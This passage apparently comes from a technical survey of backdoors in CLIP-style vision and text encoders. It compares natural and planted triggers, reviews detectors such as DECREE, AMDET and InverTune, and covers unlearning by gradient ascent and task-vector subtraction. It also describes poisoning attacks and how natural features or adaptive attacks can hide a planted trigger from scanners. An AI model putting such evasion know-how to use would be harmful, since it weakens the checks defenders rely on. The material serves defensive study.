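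Architecture also affects whether a patch works on another model. Patches found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, the type of network in many versions of CLIP. A patch found on the transformer had an ASR of 80.40% on that network and 72.40% on the ResNet-50. The transformer's patch contained recognisable features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. The training procedure had a smaller effect. Retraining one classifier with smaller batches cut the ASR of existing patterns by about 20 percentage points, but they still worked on roughly half of the images or more.

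### A repeated birthday cake

Even without an attacker, the same picture and caption can make up a larger share of web data than the 0.01% of pairs that Carlini and Terzis poisoned. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes a case in CC3M, the version of Conceptual Captions with about three million pairs. The researchers ranked its images by how isolated their embeddings were, looked through the top of the list, and found 798 similar pictures, about 0.03% of the data, with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

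They then used an adapted Neural Cleanse to find a mask and a pattern that moved images towards this caption. On a CLIP model they had trained on CC3M, the recovered pattern had an ASR of 92.38% on ImageNet photographs. On a model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, the ASR was 98.92%. They conclude that the repeated picture is an unintentional backdoor and that a popular public model has learned it.

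The pattern clearly works, but the evidence for its origin is weaker. The OpenCLIP model was trained on CC12M, a different dataset, and the paper doesn't give the number of cake pictures in it. CLIP is also supposed to match a picture of a birthday cake with a caption about one. The search began with a mask that covered the whole image and a pattern taken from a real cake picture, so at first it replaced each photograph with a cake. The penalty on the mask then encouraged it to shrink, but the paper doesn't give its final size. If the mask was still large, CLIP may just have been recognising a cake pasted over the photograph.

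To rule out an ordinary universal perturbation, the researchers repeated the search with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. Two runs gave ASRs of only 45.37% and 13.09%. But these searches started from random colours instead of a shark picture, so the starting point could explain the gap rather than the 798 copies. A better control would start from a photograph of something that appears only a few times in the data, and compare masks of equal size.

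The 798 cake pictures also differ from poisoned data, in which the pictures share only the trigger. The cake pictures have similar content throughout, so training on them doesn't teach the model to ignore a street scene around a small cake.

### A natural feature in CLIP's text encoder

The text encoder of OpenAI's own CLIP provides another example. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a detector that searches for text triggers. Gradient descent can't change one word into another in small steps, so AMDET searches for a vector $v$ that it inserts near the start of a prompt, where a word's embedding would normally go.

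The method relies on something that Wang and colleagues call feature assimilation. A text encoder produces one vector for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. When a prompt contains a planted trigger, the vectors for all its tokens become very similar, with an average cosine of about 0.8. This resembles DECREE's dense area, except that the similarity is between parts of one prompt instead of between different images. For a prompt $P$, and the same prompt $P_v$ with the vector inserted, AMDET minimises

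$$\mathcal{L}(v)=-\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i,z_j)+\lambda\cos\big(g(P),g(P_v)\big)+\gamma\cos\big(g(P_v),g_{\text{anchor}}(P_v)\big)$$

summed over a set of prompts. Here $z_i$ is the vector that the text encoder $g$ produces for token $i$ of $P_v$. The first term makes the tokens similar, and the second moves the prompt away from its original meaning. The third favours vectors that affect the suspect model differently from an *anchor model*, which is the official CLIP or an earlier model of the same family.

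When Wang and colleagues ran the search on the official CLIP text encoder, they also found a vector that made the rest of the prompt almost irrelevant. With the vector loaded, an image generator that uses this encoder produced nearly the same picture whatever else the prompt asked for. They compare the vector to a universal adversarial perturbation.

The evidence for this finding is a set of example pictures, not a measured success rate. The vector would also be harder for an attacker to use than a patch, because a person typing a prompt can enter only real tokens, and there may be no token whose embedding is close to $v$. The finding still shows that a search can find backdoor-like behaviour in the model that a defender of CLIP would normally use as the clean reference.

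### False alarms and hidden triggers

In TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams had to pick out backdoored models from a large collection. Natural backdoors caused many false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round had natural backdoors that were very hard to tell from planted ones.

One clean model had to distinguish two artificial traffic signs, both blue octagons, by a small symbol in the middle. ABS, which scans classifiers for backdoors, found a small patch that made the model classify one sign as the other, and flagged it as backdoored. The patch resembled the second sign's symbol, so the model was responding to it as it had been trained to.

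A looser size limit makes this worse. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to allow patches of up to 3,200 pixels to find them all. At that limit, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Raising DECREE's threshold involves the same trade-off.

Natural backdoors can also hide a planted one. If a scanner compares labels, as Neural Cleanse does, several small natural patches can make the planted one look normal. Take an invented classifier with nine labels. Eight of them need patches of 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74 pixels, and the attacker's label needs 20. The median is 66 and the median absolute deviation is 4, so the attacker's label has an anomaly index of

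$$\frac{66-20}{1.4826\times 4}\approx 7.8$$

and stands out clearly. Now suppose that natural backdoors reduce the four smallest clean patches to 22, 26, 30 and 34 pixels. The median falls to 34 and the deviation rises to 14. The index of the attacker's label drops to about 0.7, well below the threshold of 2, although its backdoor hasn't changed.

DECREE returns only one patch, so it can find a natural pattern and miss a planted trigger completely, as in encoder D. The next section examines a possible case in CLIP, where the recovered patch leads to "television".

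### Comparing features

Liu and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of pattern by what they activate inside the classifier. Their method, Ex-Ray, takes a patch that another scanner has found for turning class $V$ into class $T$. It first looks for the features that normally distinguish the two classes. Let $a_V$ and $a_T$ be the activations of one layer for images of each class. Ex-Ray searches for the smallest mask $M$ such that replacing the masked activations,

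$$(1-M)\odot a_V+M\odot a_T$$

makes the classifier output $T$, while the reverse replacement turns images of $T$ into $V$. It then computes a second mask in the same way, between images of $V$ with and without the patch. If the two masks have a lot in common, the patch uses the ordinary differences between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

In tests on thousands of models, Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false positives, but it also produced up to 30% more false negatives by classifying planted triggers as natural. This mistake is likely when a planted trigger uses features of its target class, as the optimised patch in BadCLIP (dual-embedding) does. Ex-Ray also needs clean examples of both classes, which a defender scanning an encoder with DECREE doesn't have.

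### The shape of the loss

AMDET instead looks at how its loss changes around the vector $v^*$ that the search returns. For a small change $\Delta$, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(v^*+\Delta)\approx\mathcal{L}(v^*)+\nabla\mathcal{L}(v^*)^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe curvature. If the gradient is zero and $H$ curves upwards in every direction, the loss forms a smooth bowl around $v^*$. Wang and colleagues expect this for a planted backdoor because the attacker's training optimised the trigger explicitly. They expect an irregular surface for a natural feature, which only the defender's search has optimised.

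AMDET computes the loss on a two-dimensional grid around $v^*$ and measures the curvature at each interior point. It accepts the feature as a planted backdoor only if at least 80% of the curvature values are positive and the first two terms of the loss also meet certain conditions.

The theoretical explanation has a gap, so the case for the method rests on its results. The attacker adjusts the model's weights to minimise one loss, while AMDET adjusts $v$ to minimise another, and a minimum of the first needn't be a minimum of the second. A search run on a clean model should also end where the gradient is close to zero, if it converges. Any remaining gradient wouldn't affect the test, because it doesn't change the second derivatives.

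Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored text encoders and 1,800 clean ones that they had fine-tuned. It detected about 89% of the backdoored encoders, and about 92% of the encoders it flagged were backdoored. For CLIP and LongCLIP, a version for longer texts, that second figure was only 87% to 88%. In one CLIP test, the published rates imply 275 correct flags and 40 false alarms. If that test included 300 clean encoders, as the overall totals suggest, AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of them.

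The curvature condition seems to help. In a separate test on CLIP, raising its threshold from 60% to 80% increased the share of flags that were correct from 63% to 76%, with less than 3% of the backdoored encoders missed. The only adaptive attack in the paper tried to prevent the tokens from becoming similar. An attacker could also train the model to make the loss surface irregular, but the paper doesn't test whether that would work.

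### Trying the patch on a reference model

A defender can also test whether the recovered patch is specific to the suspect model by trying it on a clean reference model, as described in the previous section. If the patch also works on the reference model, the suspect model's further training probably didn't create the behaviour.

This test assumes that the reference is clean and shares the suspect's natural backdoors. The transfer results make shared backdoors plausible for two models with the same architecture and pretraining, but not for a ResNet and a vision transformer. If the patch fails on the reference, its effect on the suspect could still have a natural cause, since clean fine-tuning may have created a new weakness or the search may have found a patch that depends on details of the suspect's weights.

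A defender could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real trigger as natural. This might happen with the patch from BadCLIP (dual-embedding), because it already moves images towards "banana" in a clean CLIP. Comparing the strength of the effect in the clean and suspect models would be safer than only checking whether the effect exists in the clean one.

AMDET's search includes an anchor term that discourages features the suspect model shares with the reference model. This could stop natural features from hiding planted ones. When Wang and colleagues removed the term, AMDET detected none of the backdoored encoders, possibly because the search then ended at natural features, which the curvature test rejected. The term does not help when the official CLIP is both the suspect and the anchor, because the two outputs are then identical.

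### Whether a natural backdoor is a false positive

Liu and colleagues count natural backdoors as false positives. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which people stop trusting if they raise too many false alarms, and argue that nobody should blame a model's creators for weaknesses that arise because classes are similar. They also think users should reject a model with a planted backdoor, but can keep using one with a natural backdoor if they take precautions. Replacing it may achieve little, because another model trained on the same data may well have the same weakness.

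Tao and colleagues call natural backdoors "equally dangerous". An attacker can download a classifier, find a working patch with a few hundred images and use the patch without touching the training data. On this view, a scanner that flags VGG16 has found a real vulnerability. All six researchers behind *EX-RAY* also worked on the 2024 study.

The disagreement affects how people interpret the same experiment. Sun and Kolter presented SmoothInv's inability to break clean classifiers as a strength. Tao and colleagues ran it on a clean ImageNet model, got patterns with an attack success rate of about 2%, and listed this as a failure to find natural backdoors.

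Both positions are reasonable because defenders may want to know different things. Flagging a natural backdoor is an error if the defender wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, however well the pattern works, but it may be correct if the defender wants to know whether someone could misuse the model. For example, if DECREE flags a clean encoder, the recovered patch would probably make most classifiers built on that encoder give different images the same label.

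Calling natural backdoors "equally dangerous" still slightly overstates the risk. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that looks harmless and a target that suits the attack, while someone exploiting a natural backdoor has to use whatever the search finds. All 54 models in the 2024 study had at least one natural backdoor, so a scanner that counted these as detections would correctly flag every model, but its yes-or-no verdict would not help users choose between them. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing measures of how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where natural backdoors are likely.

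Retraining can make a model less vulnerable to trigger patches without showing whether an attacker planted the vulnerability. Tao and colleagues retrained a clean CIFAR-10 classifier on images carrying natural patch triggers, generating new triggers as the model changed. The attack success rate of natural patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while clean accuracy fell by two percentage points. In a suspect model like encoder D, however, retraining on natural patches could leave the planted trigger in place.

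## When the patch points to the wrong label

DECREE returns a patch but no label, and a defender who wants to remove a backdoor usually needs both. To find the label, Abdelraheem and colleagues stamp the recovered patch on ordinary photographs, give the suspect model captions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and note which class it predicts. They then pair the patched photographs with captions for that class and use the pairs as examples of what the model should forget.

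The probe works only if the recovered patch leads to the attacker's target, which DECREE's objective doesn't guarantee. In one DECREE experiment, the patch led to a different label.

### The "television" patch

Abdelraheem and colleagues ran DECREE on a CLIP ViT-B/32 model with the SIG backdoor, which classified 99.01% of images containing the planted wave as "banana". But when they probed the model with the recovered patch, it consistently returned the label "television".

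They then tried the same patch on the original CLIP, which has no backdoor, and that model also gave "television" for every example. They concluded that the response probably comes from a bias CLIP had already learned, not from the attack.

The original CLIP is a particularly good control because the backdoored model started from its weights and differs only by ten epochs of further training, in which the poisoned captions mentioned bananas, not televisions. DECREE's search also used only the backdoored model, so it couldn't have tailored the patch to the original. If the attack had created the link between the patch and "television", we would have no reason to expect the same response from the original. With a thousand labels available, the two models are very unlikely to give the same label by chance.

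So the patch is effective, but it isn't specific to the backdoored model and doesn't match the backdoor's target. This is similar to the case of the invented encoder D, where a natural region of embedding space hid the planted one.

However, the control compares labels, not the embedding similarity that DECREE optimises, and Abdelraheem and colleagues don't report how similar the patched images' embeddings were in the original model. The patch may make these embeddings more similar in the backdoored model than in the original. If so, the attack strengthened a tendency that the original model already had.

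The size of the patch would help settle this, but the paper's table of sizes covers only BadNets, Blended and WaNet. In the original ViT-B/32, DECREE needed a patch with a PL1 of 14.74%. If the patch from the SIG model was about as large, the search probably found a region that the original CLIP also has, and DECREE wouldn't have flagged the SIG model. If the patch was much smaller, the further training may have made the region easier to reach.

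### Comparing the two models' logits

A backdoor can change a label's score without making that score the highest. For each label, CLIP computes a *logit*, which is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the label's caption, divided by the temperature. Abdelraheem and colleagues compared the distributions of these logits in the original and backdoored models. The distribution for "banana", the attacker's real target, shifted most.

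They don't give a formula for the shift. The simplest version would be the average change in each label's logit. With $s^{b}_k(x')$ for the logit of label $k$ in the backdoored model on a patched image $x'$, and $s^{c}_k(x')$ for the same logit in the clean model, it is

$$D_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[s^{b}_k(x')-s^{c}_k(x')\big]$$

and the estimated target is the label with the largest $D_k$.

The table shows how this could work, using invented logits and only four labels. CLIP's temperature is about 0.01, so a logit of 27 means a cosine similarity of 0.27.

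| Label | Clean model | Backdoored model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| television | 27.0 | 26.5 | −0.5 |
| monitor | 24.0 | 23.2 | −0.8 |
| street sign | 20.0 | 20.4 | +0.4 |
| banana | 15.0 | 21.0 | +6.0 |

Both models label the image "television", so the simple probe gives the wrong target. But the logit for "banana" has risen by 6, far more than any other. The patch presumably moves the embedding slightly in the direction that the attacker planted, but not far enough for "banana" to overtake "television".

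The comparison should use logits rather than probabilities. In this example, the probability of "television" rises from 95.2% to 95.9% because the probability of "monitor" falls, while the probability of "banana" rises from almost zero to 0.4%. A defender who looked for the largest gain in probability would choose "television" again.

Comparing only patched images still can't show that the patch caused the shift. Carlini and Terzis noticed that training on poisoned pairs can move the embeddings of captions as well as images, so the attack could have raised the "banana" logit on all images, with or without a patch.

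A defender can check this by computing the same average change on photographs without the patch and subtracting it from $D_k$. If the "banana" logit also rises by 5.5 on those photographs, the patch accounts for only 0.5 of the 6 points. The comparison would still have found the right target, but the defender could have found it without recovering a patch. Abdelraheem and colleagues don't report this check.

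### How much the SIG case shows

The "television" result comes from one attack on one version of CLIP. This single example shows that a recovered patch can lead to the wrong label, but it provides much less evidence that comparing logits reliably finds the right one.

Abdelraheem and colleagues say they compared the models on "triggered examples", but they don't say which trigger the images carried. It was probably the recovered patch, since their conclusion is about that patch. If it was the planted wave, the result would be trivial, because the backdoored model labels 99% of such images "banana" anyway. It would also be useless to a defender, who doesn't have the wave.

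They add that the logit comparison held in all the experiments in the main text, which is reassuring, but they give no figures. Their experiments with recovered patches also all had "banana" as the target, so a general rise in the "banana" logit could explain those results too. Repeating the test with several targets would be more convincing.

Abdelraheem and colleagues also suggest that backdoors may sometimes amplify a model's existing biases. The SIG case doesn't really test this idea, because the existing bias was towards "television" and the backdoor led to "banana". They list an ASR of 0.00% for the original CLIP, so it had no visible tendency to label images containing the wave as "banana". To test for amplification, they could have measured whether the "television" patch gathers embeddings more tightly after the attack.

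Like a comparison of patch sizes, the method needs a clean reference model, and legitimate further training can distort the result. For example, a shop that fine-tunes CLIP on shoe photos may find that the label "running shoe" shifts most. Some label always shifts most, even in a model without a backdoor, so the method can suggest a target only if the defender already has another reason to suspect an attack.

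### A separate search for every label

The defender can avoid relying on a single misleading patch by searching for each possible target separately, as Jindal and colleagues do in CLIP-Inspector. Finding a pattern that leads to "television" then doesn't stop the defender from also finding one that leads to "banana".

In tests by Jindal and colleagues, CLIP-Inspector flagged the attacker's label in 37 of 40 backdoored models. It also flagged three wrong labels across those models and ten clean ones. An adapted Neural Cleanse found only four of the 40 targets and flagged 140 wrong labels, while the method by Tao, Shen and colleagues found 24 and flagged 55. In most of these tests, the backdoor was in the small network that adapts the captions, but Jindal and colleagues also planted three backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, and CLIP-Inspector found the right label for those too.

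Its errors occurred on aircraft models, textures and satellite images, where even the clean task is hard. On these three datasets, the models averaged only 31% to 46% accuracy on classes they hadn't seen in training. If a model can barely tell the classes apart, a pattern for the attacker's label is less likely to stand out.

Scan time grows with the number of candidate labels. Scanning 50 labels takes just under an hour on an A100 graphics processor, so scanning all 1,000 ImageNet labels could take most of a day, even if the time per label stayed the same. A natural bias toward "television" could still cause a false alarm if that label were much easier to reach than the others.

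*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) avoids the search over labels, but it needs an image with the real trigger. It uses 300 clean images to find a universal adversarial perturbation. Adding this perturbation to a clean photograph should change its label, while an image with the planted trigger should keep the attacker's label. A label that doesn't change is therefore a candidate for the target. This can help someone monitoring a model in use, but not a defender who wants to check the model before any attack occurs.

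### Following a universal perturbation

*InverTune*, a defence that Sun, Li and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, examines which labels the model gives clean images when the perturbation is added to them. Its three stages find the target label, recover a trigger for that label and then repair the model.

In the first stage, they look for a perturbation $r$ that makes CLIP misclassify as many images as possible. With $f$ and $g$ for the image and text encoders and $t_y$ for the caption of the correct class, the search is

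$$\max_{\|r\|\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{k\neq y}\cos\big(f(x+r),g(t_k)\big)-\cos\big(f(x+r),g(t_y)\big)\Big]$$

Nothing in this objective favours a particular wrong label. The perturbation could send a dog to "sofa" and a car to "toaster". But Sun and colleagues expect that a backdoor makes one wrong label much easier to reach than the others, so that the search will drift towards it. They count how often the model predicts each label with and without the perturbation, and choose the label with the largest increase:

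$$\hat{t}=\arg\max_{k}\big(P_{\text{perturbed}}(k)-P_{\text{clean}}(k)\big)$$

They tested this on a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, using "mushroom" as the target. The table gives the increases in percentage points over 50,000 ImageNet images. (An agaric is a kind of mushroom.)

| Attack | Increase for "mushroom" | Next largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (dual-embedding) | 97.23 | agaric, 2.13 |
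| Blended | 61.06 | doormat, 4.76 |
| BadNets | 39.93 | echidna, 23.28 |
| SIG | 37.40 | agaric, 17.59 |
| WaNet | 26.38 | agaric, 25.99 |
| BadEncoder | 4.20 | pillow, 0.58 |

The target came first in all six cases, including SIG, but some of the margins were thin. For WaNet, "mushroom" beat "agaric" by only 192 images, although choosing "agaric" would have been harmless, as the repair results below show. The BadNets result is more worrying because nearly a quarter of the images were classified as "echidna", a class unrelated to the attack.

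On a clean CLIP, the most common label changed from one run to the next (examples include "wool" and "desktop computer"). A planted target should keep coming first, so repeating the search may be a useful check. The method can also fail when very few training pairs are poisoned. When Sun and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the pairs, the planted trigger itself worked on only 1.30% of images, and they couldn't identify the target.

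### Why the perturbation should drift

The perturbation doesn't have to look like the planted trigger, or even produce similar image embeddings. In a model backdoored with BadCLIP (dual-embedding), Sun and colleagues found that perturbed images and triggered images formed separate clusters, both apart from the real pictures of mushrooms. Both clusters were still much closer to captions about mushrooms than to other captions.

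They explain this with an assumption about what the attack does to the encoder. If $P$ is the planted trigger, then adding it shifts every image by roughly the same vector:

$$f(x+P)\approx f(x)+v$$

where $v$ points towards the target's caption. They argue that moving in this direction is then the easiest way to bring many images close to a wrong caption, so the best universal perturbation must have the same effect as the trigger.

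Some evidence supports a shared direction of this kind. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied 33 backdoored classifiers. For each one, they averaged the difference in internal activations between images with and without the trigger. When they added this single vector to the activations of clean images, the classifier assigned the target label to 93.7% of those images, on average.

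The argument still assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that no natural direction is as easy to reach as the planted one. It also assumes that a direction that is efficient in embedding space is easy to reach by changing pixels, but the limit $\delta$ applies to the pixels. A natural pattern that sends images to "television" might need a smaller change than anything that activates the backdoor. The drift towards "echidna" in the BadNets model shows that other directions can compete with the planted one.

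Sun and colleagues also report that perturbed and triggered images produce nearly identical output probabilities. For SIG, they give a KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, of about 0.0003. This can't describe the predicted labels, because the planted wave produced "mushroom" on 82.57% of images and the perturbation on about 38%, and that gap alone would give a divergence of at least 0.4. The table of label increases is therefore better evidence. Perhaps the researchers computed the probabilities from raw cosines without CLIP's temperature, which would make almost any two outputs look alike.

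### Recovering a trigger for a known label

Once they have a label, Sun and colleagues search for a mask $m$ and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse and DECREE. They minimise

$$5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+0.01\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term moves the patched image towards the target's caption and away from the other captions. The second limits how far the image's embedding moves from where it started, the third keeps the image looking similar, and the last favours a small mask. Unlike DECREE's loss, this one rewards patches that lead to a specific label, so a successful search produces a patch that matches the target if the label from the first stage is correct.

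In the third stage, they compare the network's activations on clean and patched images. They choose the layers where the patch makes an unusually large difference, then use clustering to pick the most affected neurons in them. In the ResNet-50, this selects only the final group of layers. They train just these neurons for 200 steps on a single batch of 64 clean images and their patched copies. One part of the loss makes the activations on the two versions agree, and another keeps the match between clean images and captions close to what it was before.

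The whole process takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card. The results on ImageNet were:

| Attack | ASR of planted trigger | ASR of recovered patch | Planted trigger's ASR after repair | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.73% | 83.73% | 0.02% | 58.21%, 56.12% |
| Blended | 96.35% | 90.21% | 0.14% | 58.74%, 53.50% |
| SIG | 82.57% | 76.38% | 0.28% | 58.30%, 54.27% |
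| WaNet | 96.18% | 90.81% | 0.09% | 58.64%, 54.76% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 75.58% | 1.02% | 53.10%, 55.84% |
| BadCLIP (dual-embedding) | 98.36% | 89.72% | 0.49% | 58.32%, 55.25% |

The result for BadCLIP (dual-embedding) is the most impressive, because the best of the four other defences compared left the attack's ASR at 17.78%. The repair lowered that model's clean accuracy by 3.07 percentage points. Clean accuracy fell by more than five points for Blended but rose for BadEncoder, an attack that had reduced it. Repairing BadCLIP (dual-embedding) lowered accuracy more on vision transformers, by 6.14 points on ViT-B/32 and 6.98 on ViT-B/16.

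Sun and colleagues also tested two attacks meant to make the patch harder to recover. One reduced the recovered patch's ASR to 63.51%, but the repair still brought the planted trigger's ASR close to zero. Both attacks mainly targeted the second stage, and the first stage still found the right label. Sun and colleagues didn't test an attack that tries to make universal perturbations drift towards a decoy label.

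### What a wrong label costs

To test how much the repair depends on the label, Sun and colleagues deliberately used wrong labels on the model with the BadCLIP (dual-embedding) backdoor. They took three labels from lower down the list of label increases and chose a fourth, "bee", at random.

| Label used for the repair | Planted trigger's ASR after repair | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom (correct) | 0.49% | 55.25% |
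| agaric | 0.97% | 55.70% |
| maillot (a swimsuit) | 49.38% | 55.99% |
| cardigan | 57.56% | 56.19% |
| bee | 78.88% | 56.48% |

A near synonym works almost as well as the real target. This can help if the attacker's target isn't on the defender's list, because a closely related label may be. But an unrelated label leaves most of the backdoor in place. "Television" is about as far from "banana" as "bee" is from "mushroom", so a defender who trusted the patch from the SIG model could have got a similar result. Clean accuracy wouldn't have revealed the mistake, since it was slightly higher with the wrong labels.

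A repair needs a suitable pattern as well as the right label. Sun and colleagues repeated the repair with ordinary adversarial examples aimed at "mushroom", in which each image gets its own small change. The ASR fell only to 33.42%, compared with 0.49% for the recovered patch. Jindal and colleagues' repair experiments had left open whether any pattern that leads to the attacker's label would work, and this result suggests that some don't. The test is imperfect because a single patch that works on every image may teach the model more than a different change for each.

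### Why one search found the target and the other did not

Sun and colleagues used the same SIG wave as Abdelraheem and colleagues, with the same strength and number of bands. Their backdoor was weaker, with an ASR of 82.57% instead of 99.01%, yet the optimised perturbation drifted to the right label. So a faint backdoor alone doesn't explain why the DECREE patch missed "banana".

The choice of target probably isn't the reason either. Sun and colleagues also repaired a model with a BadCLIP (dual-embedding) backdoor aimed at "banana", reducing its ASR from 98.16% to 1.14%. However, that attack is an easy case for their method because its patch already moves images towards the target in a clean CLIP, which helps a search for existing weaknesses.

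The difference between the networks could matter. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that earlier work linking adversarial examples to backdoor targets was limited to convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, whereas the "television" patch came from a vision transformer. But architecture can't be the whole explanation. Abdelraheem and colleagues describe only SIG as a problem, so the patches DECREE recovered from the same transformer with BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors apparently did lead to "banana".

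Those results also show that a trigger covering the whole picture doesn't always cause the problem. The shape of the SIG trigger may matter more. One cycle of its wave is about 37 pixels wide, so a 16 × 16 area contains less than half a cycle and looks like a smooth change in brightness. Blended noise has its full texture in every small area, so a small patch could contain something like the Blended trigger but very little of the wave. Sun and colleagues add their perturbation to the picture, as the attacker adds the wave, and a perturbation that covers the whole picture can include broad bands. This explanation is speculative, but it fits all of these results.

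The two searches also measure success differently. DECREE does not use captions and requires an average similarity above 0.99. A working backdoor may not reach that threshold, so a natural region around "television" might meet it with a smaller patch. Sun and colleagues' search measures success by the captions, where a CLIP backdoor has its effect.

*Universal Soldier* (2023) describes this competition in a small classifier for handwritten digits. A search for the attacker's class could use either the digit's own shape or the planted trigger, and it tended to find the trigger because that was the stronger feature. The paper warns that on larger datasets, natural features may be strong enough to produce perturbations about the same size as the trigger. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of pictures, so it probably has many such features.

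Running both searches on the same SIG model would show which of these differences matters, but neither paper does this. It would also test a weakness in Sun and colleagues' method, which compares perturbed images with ordinary ones in the same suspect model. By that measure, the DECREE patch from the SIG model would still point to "television", because nearly all of the increase would go to that label. Only the comparison with a clean model showed that the original CLIP responded to the patch in the same way.

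## Unlearning a backdoor with a recovered patch

The patched photographs, paired with captions for the inferred target, form the *forget set*, the examples that define what an unlearning method should remove. Abdelraheem and colleagues first built forget sets with the planted trigger, to see how well unlearning works under ideal conditions, and then with DECREE's patch. They compared gradient ascent with their own method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic).

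### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training changes a model's weights to lower the loss, and gradient ascent changes them to raise it. With $\theta$ for the weights, $\mathcal{L}_F$ for the loss on the forget set and $\eta$ for the learning rate, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\theta)$$

A model with the banana backdoor has a low loss on a triggered street scene captioned "a photo of a banana". Raising that loss pushes the embeddings of the scene and the caption apart, which weakens the backdoor.

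It is hard to know when to stop gradient ascent. Training that lowers a loss slows down near a minimum, but gradient ascent may not slow down and can keep changing the weights long after the trigger has stopped working. In tests with the planted trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two passes through the forget set could match TBAR, while further passes often caused sharp drops in clean accuracy. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier method, BAERASER, which recovers a trigger and then unlearns it, also with an extra penalty to limit the loss of accuracy.

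### Subtracting the backdoor

TBAR starts by making the backdoor stronger:

1. Take the suspect model's weights $\theta_b$ and fine-tune them on the forget set in the ordinary way, lowering the loss. This gives new weights $\theta_{b+t}$.
2. Subtract the old weights from the new ones. The result is a *task vector*, $\hat\tau_t=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b$.
3. Subtract a multiple of this vector from the suspect model:

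$$\hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\,\hat\tau_t$$

4. Try a range of values for $\alpha$ and use a small validation set to choose one.

The idea comes from model-editing research, which found that adding a task vector to a pretrained model gives it a skill and subtracting the vector removes that skill. TBAR treats the backdoor as a skill that can be removed this way.

TBAR and gradient ascent are more closely related than they look. If the fine-tuning consisted of a single step of plain gradient descent, the task vector would be $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\theta_b)$, and subtracting it $\alpha$ times would give

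$$\theta_b+\alpha\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\theta_b)$$

which is one step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\alpha\eta$. The methods diverge after that. Gradient ascent computes each new gradient in a model that it has already partly damaged. TBAR computes all its gradients while the loss is falling, then moves the opposite way in a straight line. Abdelraheem and colleagues think this fixed direction is why TBAR is more stable.

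They also found that enlarging the forget set did not clearly improve the results, and that adding clean images to it made them worse. Its content therefore seems to matter more than its size, which is a concern when the trigger it contains is only an estimate from DECREE.

### Weight disentanglement

Subtracting a vector removes only the backdoor if the weights store the backdoor separately from everything else. Abdelraheem and colleagues state this as a hypothesis. Let $\theta_0$ be the original model's weights, $\tau_c$ the change that improves performance on clean images and $\tau_t$ the change that creates the backdoor. *Weight disentanglement* means that

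$$f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)=\begin{cases}f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean}\\ f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ has the trigger}\end{cases}$$

So the trigger vector has no effect on clean images, and the clean vector has none on triggered ones.

To test this, they scaled the estimated trigger vector so that subtracting it reduced the ASR to zero. They defined the clean vector as the rest of the change from the original model to the backdoored one. They then counted how often the model with both vectors gave a different label from the model with only the relevant one. Colour maps show a large area where this error is low, but the paper gives no numbers for it.

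The clean-image half of this test adds little. With both vectors at full strength, the combined model is the backdoored model, and the model with only the clean vector is the one TBAR repaired, so the error on clean images only measures how often the repair changes a label. The error on triggered images is more informative because it shows whether adding the trigger vector to the original, unattacked CLIP is enough to create the backdoor.

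The repairs also support the hypothesis. Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder for three classification tasks (CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the scene dataset SUN397) and planted BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors in separate copies. When the forget set contained the planted trigger, TBAR reduced the average ASR from more than 91% to less than 2% in all nine combinations of task and backdoor, and the models kept at least 94.9% of their clean accuracy.

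That last figure slightly overstates how much the repair preserved, because the original CLIP already did well on these tasks. On ImageNet, fine-tuning with BadNets poison raised clean accuracy from 59.58% to 67.23%, and TBAR lowered it to 63.85%. The repaired model kept 95% of the backdoored model's accuracy but only 56% of the gain from fine-tuning. It kept 71% of the gain on SUN397 and 88% on CIFAR-100. The separation is useful but imperfect, and it was weaker in ConvNeXt, a convolutional version of CLIP. Removing BadNets from the SUN397 model there lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and left an ASR of 5.11%.

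### Moving a vector to another model

If a trigger vector captures the backdoor, it should also work on other models with the same trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from backdoored ImageNet models, whose target was "orange", and subtracted them from CIFAR-100 and SUN397 models. The CIFAR-100 models had the same target. The SUN397 models had the same triggers but a different target, "river".

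| Attack | Model and target | Clean accuracy before and after | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-100, orange | 88.82%, 84.59% | 99.93%, 0.02% |
| BadNets | SUN397, river | 74.76%, 69.29% | 91.20%, 0.99% |
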